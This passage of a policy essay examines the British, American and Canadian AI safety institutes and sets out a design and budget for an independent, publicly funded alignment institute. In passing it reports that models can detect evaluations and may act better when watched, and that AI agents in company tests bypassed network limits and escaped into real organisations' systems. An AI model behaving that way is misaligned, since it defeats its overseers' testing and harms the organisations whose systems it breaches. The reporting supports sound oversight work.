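The comparison group would also be different. Most HHMI investigators would otherwise have stayed at their universities on NIH grants and published what they found. Many scientists at a public alignment institute might otherwise work for AI companies, with better access to models and more computing power but less freedom to publish. They might even do better research there, but the institute could still be worth its cost if it published results that a company would have kept private.

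## Government-run AI safety institutes and their changing mandates

Alignment researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models before their public release. The institute is part of the government's science department and has no statute of its own. Working inside the government gives the researchers access to models, secrets and ministers that a university would struggle to get, but it also lets ministers rename, redirect or close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

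### How the British institute works

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in November 2023 from a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The AI Security Institute says it is legally a directorate, a division of a department. Its directors are therefore officials who answer to ministers. One of the two current directors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026. She then became the institute's vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has no equivalent of a Max Planck Section, which can stop the Senate from removing a director.

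The UK's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers study how much AI systems help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how AI could influence people's views. They also work on alignment and on control, which means overseeing a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. By December 2025 they had evaluated more than 30 models (techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025)).

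In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its stated annual budget, for testing, research and technical standards. The same package included a new biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

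Ministers also give the institute new tasks at short notice. In October it began working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered its expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These are sensible tasks for a government body, but they leave the people doing them less time for research questions of their own.

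### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the minister who later pushed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks to national security and on crime, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a page by ADS, a defence and aerospace trade association. The government added a team on criminal misuse and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

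Critics saw the change as a retreat. Britain had just declined to sign an international declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the two decisions and described the government's AI plans as "now unburdened by those pesky ethics". Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge its decisions.

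The institute's later work partly supports both sides. techUK (2025) reported that its research agenda of May 2025 still covered human control of AI, the manipulation of opinions and widespread disruption to society. Alignment is still on its list of subjects in 2026. The change therefore seems to have done little harm to alignment research, and calling the subject a security problem may even have made it easier to fund. Researchers who wanted the institute to study whether AI systems discriminate against job applicants had more reason to object to the change.

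For alignment researchers, the way Kyle made the change is more worrying than the change itself. He narrowed the institute's purpose in a speech when it was only 15 months old. A later minister who considered alignment too speculative could remove it from the institute's work in the same way.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The institute tests unreleased models because their developers let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that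 this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

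Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between press reports of the request and press reports of its reversal. Anthropic had held back a model before the first report, so the interruption was probably somewhat longer.

After this episode, an alignment institute seeking access to models also has to worry about the government of the country where the companies are based, as well as the companies and its own ministers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A self-governing institute in Germany could face the same restriction, and would then need German ministers to negotiate for it.

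Models with open weights, which anyone can download, avoid this difficulty. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An independent institute could therefore do a lot of useful work on open models without anyone's consent, although it might miss a danger that appeared first in the newest closed models.

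### The American and Canadian institutes

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Joe Biden. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

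President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also began to assess foreign AI systems and took on the task of resisting foreign regulation that the government considered a burden on American companies.

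That September the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, and other researchers can check much of it because DeepSeek publishes the models' weights. But it was also what the Commerce Department wanted to hear. A report that an American company's model was unsafe would be a better test of the centre's independence.

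Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the federal innovation ministry. Unusually for a government body, the institute splits its research into two streams. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, which also funds the AI professors at Vector and Mila, runs a programme for researchers' own proposals. A minister does not choose between those proposals but can still cut the whole budget.

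| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| Basis | Government decision | Department's decision after a presidential order | Government decision |
| Parent body | Science department | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | Innovation ministry |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | None |
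| Public money | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for 2024 | C$50 million over the first five years |

The American figure is old, but Britain clearly spends much more on its institute than Canada, whose C$50 million averages C$10 million a year.

A draft federal bill from June 2026 would make the American centre the main licensing body for private organisations that check frontier models for catastrophic risks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Another bill, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo such a check every six months. The licensing role would give the Commerce Department influence over who may evaluate the developers, even if the department never tested a model itself.

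### The Alignment Project

The British institute also funds outside researchers, mainly through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million. The Canadian institute joined as a partner, as did CIFAR, UKRI, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon provided cloud computing.

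In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft also joined, raising the total to £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. The government announced a first group of about 60 projects in eight countries. If all the money went to these projects, each would get £450,000 on average, enough to employ a few researchers for two or three years.

Suppose the computer scientist who studies why language models give false answers wins one of these grants. She remains employed by her university, not by the institute or a sponsor. But the institute has chosen the broad research problems, and she has to describe her project in advance and apply again when the money runs out. She also has less legal protection than a UKRI grant holder, because the 2017 Act applies the Haldane principle to the minister's dealings with UKRI but not to a department's own grants.

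The companies' role is harder to judge. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection and would pay for more projects that had already passed review. Pooling the money helps because no grantee depends on a single company. Still, a researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's training methods make models deceptive might hesitate to apply to a fund that OpenAI supports. One of the project's expert advisers, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so someone else should judge such a proposal.

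A grant-funded researcher's freedom to publish depends largely on what she needs besides money. If she works on mathematical theory or open models, a grant and some computing time may be enough, and she has little reason to let anyone see her paper in advance. If she needs to look inside an unreleased model, the developer can demand confidentiality and a right to check the manuscript, whatever her grant agreement says about publication.

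Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not want the institute to become a research funder, because they fear this would overstretch its technical staff. They would prefer that it develop a research agenda with ARIA on topics such as AI verification, which means checking claims about how a company built and tested a system. Their concern about staff time is reasonable, since people who can judge alignment proposals can usually also test models. But the institute's staff know the field unusually well, and another funder would have to find reviewers who do.

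### What closeness to government makes possible

Staff at a government institute who have security clearance can use classified information. If an intelligence agency learns that a hostile state is exploiting a weakness in one model, it can tell them, and they can test other models for the same weakness. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A self-governing institute could seek clearance for a few people, but secret work would be awkward for an organisation that hires from around the world and wants to publish its results.

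Companies also have reasons to cooperate with a government that they don't have with a university. A warning about a dangerous flaw helps them fix it before release, and the government may later regulate them or buy their products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

The institute can also warn the prime minister directly. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November, the day he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

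The letter became public because the prime minister wanted it to, and it supported his call for international rules. If the directors had written that his policy was inadequate, he could have kept the letter private, leaving them to choose between silence and a leak. The institute does publish research, including a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*, but no statute guarantees its right to do so.

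### What a government institute cannot do

The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Rost rates the institute's power to correct or stop unsafe systems as "failing", the lowest of four grades. The ratings are one person's judgement, but this one is based on the institute's lack of legal powers. Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access.

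Parliament could change this. Rost notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations mandatory, but the government had not passed it by early 2026. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said in the autumn he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese also quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Narayan (2026) was more open and promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

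A British law would also have limited reach over companies that develop their models in the United States. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company might then release the model elsewhere first.

Some American states have gone further than either national government. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues point out that companies volunteer for or pay for most outside evaluations today, and in both cases largely control the terms.

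Access alone would not settle whether a model is safe. Rost cites research in which frontier models could detect tests with up to 80 percent accuracy. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass a compulsory evaluation as easily as a voluntary one. Finding out why it behaves differently may take years of research, and the institute needs the same staff to test new models before release.

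The institute also has no guarantee of outlasting the governments that support it. A new prime minister could fold it into an intelligence agency or limit its research to cyberattacks by reorganising a department, whereas the Hungarian government had to pass a law to take the Academy's institutes. Rost warns that nothing would replace the British institute if it lost political support. Its testing software, Inspect, would survive because it is open source and other countries' institutes already use it, but the companies would have no obligation to give a successor the same access.

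## Designing a publicly funded, self-governing alignment institute

LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is probably the closest existing thing to a publicly funded alignment institute that no minister controls. It is building "Scientist AI", a system to monitor AI agents and limit what they do. Scientist AI should have no memory or goals of its own, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

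Donors gave LawZero about US$30 million at its launch, and a later grant helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany jointly offered up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Germany will pay half, or €100 million, for research at a new German site, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and to set up its own computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

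LawZero chose a non-profit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". That keeps shareholders out but does little to limit pressure from governments, which would now supply well over four-fifths of the money LawZero has announced. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". In February, Canada and Germany had already named LawZero as a possible partner when they set up an alliance to reduce their technological dependence, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). A finding that Scientist AI does not work would therefore be awkward for both governments, although none of this amounts to interference.

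The two governments came close to the Harnack principle by picking an outstanding scientist and agreeing to fund what he wanted to build. But LawZero is committed to one main approach, and its researchers have an obvious reason to hope it succeeds. An institute with several independent departments could pursue rival approaches and have each department test the others' results.

### Proposals for independent laboratories

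Mathematicians have made the clearest recent call for public laboratories outside industry. In the *Leiden Declaration*, which grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) ask funders and professional bodies to support laboratories for automated mathematics that are "administratively and financially independent from industry". They also want governments to pay for public computing. They fear that companies will draw researchers towards problems that suit AI tools, and that mathematicians who work with companies must accept unequal terms.

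The same worries apply to alignment research, but the remedy is harder to use there because a laboratory that refused company money would still depend on developers for access to closed models.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give an economic reason for public funding of AI tests. In their model, the usefulness of a test question for telling the best AI systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

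where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far developers have seen the question or trained for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. Suppose a well-matched question has φ = 0.8. While it is secret, with z = 0.1, its value is 0.72. If it leaks and z rises to 0.9, its value falls to 0.08, and someone has to write a new one. As models improve, fewer experts can do that.

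A company that produces such tests earns only part of what they are worth to everyone else, so it invests too little in them. Esposito and Zhang therefore want lasting public or quasi-public funding and independent governance. The argument probably extends to alignment methods, since a developer that finds a way to make models more honest gains little when its rivals' customers benefit. But developers have strong commercial reasons to make their own models reliable, so they will do some of this research anyway.

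An alignment institute could also have parent organisations in several countries, as the Advanced Research Consortium does, although that was not created for alignment. The Institute for Advanced Study in the United States, the Max Planck Society and Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science founded the consortium in Berlin in October 2026. They want it to support curiosity-driven research across national and disciplinary borders, according to the Max Planck Society's *ARC Founded in Berlin*.

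### Law, funders and time

Suppose Germany, Canada and a third country want to found an alignment institute with five departments. If they make it part of a ministry, it can start within weeks, but a minister can redirect it just as quickly. One such government body is the AI safety institute that Germany's federal government founded in June 2026 to assess risks and review laws for emergencies (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

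An institute with its own statute is safer, because a minister who wants to change it has to go to parliament. A later majority can still repeal the statute, as Hungary's experience showed. A private association gives ministers no authority over its staff or internal rules, but its leaders may end up supervising themselves. The founders could combine these forms by creating an association with a supervisory board that its president doesn't chair, and passing a short law for the things only a parliament can provide, such as money and a right of access to models.

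A single funder can make decisions quickly, but it can also close the institute alone. With three equal funders, a hostile government could withdraw only a third of the budget, and a reserve could cover the gap for a year or two. However, negotiations would be slower, and each country would push to spend its money at home, as Germany plans to do with its half of LawZero's funding.

Private donors could add a fourth source. The technology investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to EQS-Media's *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). Even if one institute received all of it, it would get only €7 million to €17 million a year. The institute would also have to ask any such donor whether they own shares in companies whose models it tests.

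Annual budgets let parliaments correct mistakes, but they also let a minister threaten the institute every year. A ten-year commitment protects it better, until the last few years, when everyone starts to worry about renewal. The governments could avoid this by extending the commitment by one year every year. A government that wanted to leave would stop extending it, and the institute would have almost ten years to replace the money. However, a weak institute would also survive for a long time. Parliaments could still break the commitment, so the rule would mainly make a sudden cut more embarrassing.

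### Directors, review and staff

If ministers choose the directors, voters have an indirect say, but a minister can prefer someone who will not cause trouble. Sitting directors may choose people who think as they do. A committee with a majority of outside scientists would reduce both risks, especially if some members doubted the prevailing approaches to alignment. The founders would need such a committee anyway, because a new institute has no directors to consult.

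Careful searches take time. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) has 86 faculty members and added five in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A new institute that wanted to fill five directorships in two years would have to search quickly in a field where companies compete for the same people.

A director could hold a permanent research post but head a department only for renewable seven-year terms. This resembles the Max Planck rule, except that outsiders should decide on renewal and should sometimes refuse it. A director who lost her department could keep a small group and two years of funding to finish existing projects. Some directors would choose safer projects as the decision approached, but American biomedical investigators who could lose their funding still did unusually risky and successful work.

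Annual reviews would catch a failing department early but would also encourage quick, unimportant results. The institute could instead have outside reviewers make a short advisory visit each year, with no effect on the budget, and conduct a full evaluation in the sixth year that could change it. Reviewers with financial ties to AI companies should be a minority on the board and should not judge work on those companies' models. Excluding them completely would leave few reviewers who understand the newest systems.

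The board also needs members who think many warnings about AI are exaggerated. Otherwise everyone involved in a review would have a professional interest in the problem remaining serious.

Junior researchers need contracts long enough for them to reasonably finish their work, and a fund outside the director's control that can pay for extensions. A committee with an outside chair should hear complaints against directors. These rules have few drawbacks, though they take away some of a director's power to dismiss people who are not doing their jobs.

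Alignment researchers may also need to stop a dangerous experiment. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt production and nobody may punish them for it. They also propose that an outside supervisor hold in confidence the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior employees can object without retaliation. In a group of seven, colleagues would probably guess the name, so protection from dismissal matters more than secrecy.

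### Company money, pay and computing

The strictest rule would ban money, free services and paid consultancies from any developer whose models the institute studies. It would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the institute would lose joint projects and informal advice from people who train frontier models. A looser rule could cap funding from all companies combined at 5 percent of the institute's income. The institute could then easily survive the loss of a sponsor, but that sponsor could still influence the one department it funded.

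The institute could combine the two rules by taking no money from model developers and limited sums from other companies, such as banks or hospital suppliers. It should pay the normal price to use commercial models, because researchers who build their experiments around free credits would have to stop if the developer withdrew them.

Public-sector pay scales keep costs down and are easy to defend to taxpayers, but AI companies can easily beat them. Matching the companies would be very expensive and might attract people mainly interested in money. Published supplements for scarce skills are a reasonable compromise. Using data on more than 1,000 professionals from the platform micro1, Esposito and Zhang find a pay premium for the kind of expert judgement that is hard to reduce to rules. Their data come from short-term evaluation work, so they are a poor guide to the salary needed to persuade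 someone to leave an AI company for seven years.

For computing, the institute could buy chips, rent them or share a public cluster. Its own chips would always be available to its researchers but would soon become outdated. Renting is more flexible but exposes the institute to higher prices. A public cluster costs less, but its operator decides whose work runs first. A sensible approach would be to buy or lease enough chips for daily work and apply for time on a public cluster when a project needs much more.

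### Access, publication and security

An institute can study open models without a developer's approval, but if it used only those, it would study some dangers late. Voluntary agreements with developers cover newer models, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. These evaluators could see training records and unreleased models, which would help them answer the questions that outsiders find hardest. Kalkar and colleagues warn that disagreements over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

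Parliaments could instead require developers that sell frontier models in their countries to admit accredited researchers. Official recognition alone would not guarantee access. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations obtain state recognition as verifiers of AI systems, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use them. A legal right of access would prevent a company that was displeased with the institute from shutting it out, but it could also lead developers to delay or withhold products in the countries that required it.

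Publication rules have to account for details that are dangerous to publish. If a researcher finds a way to remove a model's safeguards, the developer needs time to repair them. The institute could give the company 60 days to comment and fix the problem, then publish whether or not the company agrees. It should refuse any contract that lets a developer veto publication, even if it sometimes loses access to a model as a result. Alper, Barany and colleagues want scientific organisations to give researchers legal help when they negotiate with companies, and an alignment institute would need its own lawyers for the same reason.

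Publishing test questions would destroy much of their value. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret but making the procedures public, so that other scientists could learn how the institute wrote, checked and scored a test. Outside reviewers could inspect the current questions in a secure room, and the institute could publish old questions once it had replaced them.

An institute that studies dangerous AI agents could itself cause an accident. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not realise its importance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually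 found four cases in which its models had escaped from an outside evaluator's test environment and entered real organisations' systems.

A separate security team should therefore be able to stop any experiment, even over a director's objection. This would delay some research, and a cautious team could use its power too often. The institute could limit such overuse by making the team explain each stop in writing and letting a panel from outside the department review it within a few days.

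### A budget for five departments

Suppose each of the five departments has 30 people, with a director, an assistant and four groups of seven. Another 50 people work in engineering, security, law and administration, so the institute has 200 staff. That is ten people for each of its 20 groups. ISTA plans to have 150 groups and more than 2,000 employees by 2036, or more than 13 people per group, though it also needs technicians for its laboratories.

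Staff costs at the Max Planck Society averaged about €72,600 per employee in 2025, and its remaining income came to about €63,200 per employee. The second figure could serve as an estimate of what an alignment institute would need for buildings, equipment and other running costs, though it is probably generous for an institute with no telescopes or laboratory animals.

The budget assumes a computing cluster of 75 servers, the size that Mila planned for its researchers, with eight chips in each server and a price of €3 per chip per hour. It also assumes supplements of €100,000 for each of 80 researchers and engineers, and €3 million for security.

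| Yearly cost | Calculation | € million | € million if compute costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic staff costs | 200 × €72,600 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Pay supplements | 80 × €100,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Compute | 600 chips × 8,760 hours × €3 | 15.8 | 157.7 |
| Buildings, equipment and other costs | 200 × €63,200 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Fund for contract extensions | 15 years of employment × €72,600 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
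| Secure rooms and outside security tests | Assumed | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 55.0 | 196.9 |

The institute would cost €55 million a year, or about 2.5 percent of the Max Planck Society's basic grant. That is most of the extra money the society received in 2025. The C$300 million for LawZero would fund the institute for a little over three and a half years. Doubling the pay supplements would add €8 million, so even a large error in the salary estimates would not change the budget much.

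Compute, by contrast, would rise from 29 to 80 percent of the budget if it cost ten times as much or the researchers needed ten times as many chips. The institute could not cover the extra €142 million by cutting elsewhere, because that is more than three times what it spends on everything else. If the governments refused to pay more, a tenfold rise in price would leave the researchers with 60 chips, and they would have to concentrate on theory, small models and experiments that others had already run.

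Even €158 million a year is very little by the standards of AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to US$517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread over ten years, that would still be more than US$50 billion a year. A public institute cannot realistically train its own frontier models. More computing would help it run larger experiments, but it would still need access to models trained by others.

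The budget also makes a permanent endowment unlikely. If the endowment earned 3 percent a year after inflation, the founders would need about €1.8 billion for the cheaper version of the institute and €6.6 billion for the one with expensive compute. An endowment would protect the institute well against a hostile minister, but the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's losses show that inflation can destroy one.

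### Decades of funding in a field that changes in months

A permanent appointment seems odd in a field where models are outdated within a year. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

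If that pace continued, a director's seven-year term would cover as much progress as 14 years at the earlier rate, and a director who stayed for 20 years would see 40 years' worth. She might still be an excellent scientist, but the committee that chose her could not have judged her ability to study systems so different from the ones it knew.

The estimate applies to clearly specified tasks at one company, and nobody knows whether the pace will hold. Much alignment research is hard to specify because researchers still disagree about how to recognise success. AI may therefore speed up developing models more than checking them. In that case, independent research would be more necessary and more likely to fall behind.

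Long-term funding is easier to defend than long-term leadership, because a department with a block grant can change projects immediately. The institute can keep its secure budget, review every seven years whether each director should continue to lead a department, and reserve some computing for unforeseen questions.

The institute would still start late. If the governments need two years to agree and the directors produce their best results four or five years later, the first major findings will arrive around 2033. Somebody who expects AI to outperform the best human researchers before then should prefer to fund existing groups now. Somebody less certain could fund both those groups and the institute, since €55 million a year is a modest price for having an independent institute if progress is slower.

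### Dependence on the companies

Control over access gives companies some of the influence that the ban on their money was supposed to prevent. METR had internal data for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publication could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion against the best evidence for it.

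Government backing doesn't necessarily solve this either. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was in contact with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not tested the model itself by late October 2026, according to Hesse (2026) in *Bundesregierung*. A new institute without the agency's official role could not assume it would do better.

The institute can limit the damage by keeping some departments independent of closed models. If three of its five departments worked on theory and open models, a company that withdrew access would disrupt the other two but not threaten the whole institute. Agreements with several developers and a rule that the institute publishes every refusal would also help. A company might still accept some bad publicity to keep a serious fault secret, so these measures would reduce its influence but not remove it.

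A legal right of access would do more, and only governments can create one. They would probably also have to defend it against the companies' home government. The institute would then depend less on the companies and more on ministers.

### Political control

Ministers may support alignment research because they expect it to produce national technology. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presented LawZero's project as an alternative to potentially uncontrollable AI agents. If an institute found that this alternative was also potentially uncontrollable, or that a domestic company's model was unsafe, its funders might lose interest, even if they never told a scientist what to study.

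Having several funders and long notice periods slows this kind of pressure. The institute could also publish any request from a minister about its research, which would discourage quiet suggestions. But if all three governments wanted a promising national product and no bad news, they could reduce their contributions together.

Some political influence is legitimate. Taxpayers can reasonably ask why they pay for an alignment institute rather than a hospital, and elected governments have to set the institute's total budget. They can do so without choosing its directors or reading its papers before publication. The institute is independent in practice if a government that dislikes a result has to wait years, and persuade other governments, before it can punish the people who found it.

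### One institute, several institutes or a department

The founders could build one large institute, five small ones in different countries, or a single department in an existing research society. In the comparison below, each small institute has one 30-person department, 20 support staff and its own €3 million security budget. The department in an existing society has 30 people and a fifth of the large institute's computing, and uses the society's administration.

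| | One large institute | Five small institutes | One new department |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 250 | 30 |
| Approximate yearly cost | €55 million | €74 million | €9 million |
| Start | Slow, because it needs a new organisation | Slow, and at different times in different countries | Fast, if the society agrees |
| A hostile government | Can obstruct all the work if it hosts the institute | Can obstruct one-fifth of the work | Faces the society's existing protections |
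| Talks with AI companies | One strong negotiator | Weak, unless the institutes negotiate together | Depends on the society's support |
| A bad director | Damages one of five departments | Damages a whole institute | Damages the whole effort |

Five small institutes would cost about a third more than one large one, mainly because each needs its own administrators and secure rooms. But no single country could close down the whole effort, and the institutes could hire people who did not want to move abroad and check one another's findings. However, they could easily compete for the same researchers, and a company could offer access only to the least demanding of the five.

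A new department in an existing society is the cheapest and probably the fastest option. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen would be an obvious place, since it already has computing staff and directors in related fields. The new director would have a block grant and outside reviewers from the start. But the department would carry the usual risk of being built around one person, and it could not test many rival approaches to alignment.

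Departments in different countries can work together without forming a single institution. The Max Planck Society already runs joint centres with foreign partners, and each side can raise its own money. In one centre with German, American and Taiwanese members, National Taiwan University and Taiwan's science council pay for the Taiwanese part. These centres are usually much smaller than the institute described in the budget. According to the Max Planck Society, a new centre for fusion research with Columbia University has $13.3 million for five years.

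A sensible start would be three departments in existing societies in different countries, costing about €27 million a year. The departments could share computing, negotiate jointly with AI companies and agree to repeat one another's most important experiments. If the work went well, the governments could add departments or found a larger institute, with several experienced directors to help choose new directors. The governments could also close a department when its director's term ended if the work went badly.

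Ministers could not order this, however. Under the Max Planck Society's rules, its scientists prepare the choice of subjects and directors, and they might decide that another field deserved the money more. A government could offer a special grant for alignment, but that would be the kind of steering that block grants are meant to avoid. It could also raise the basic grant and make the scientific case for alignment in the Senate, but the society might still turn it down.
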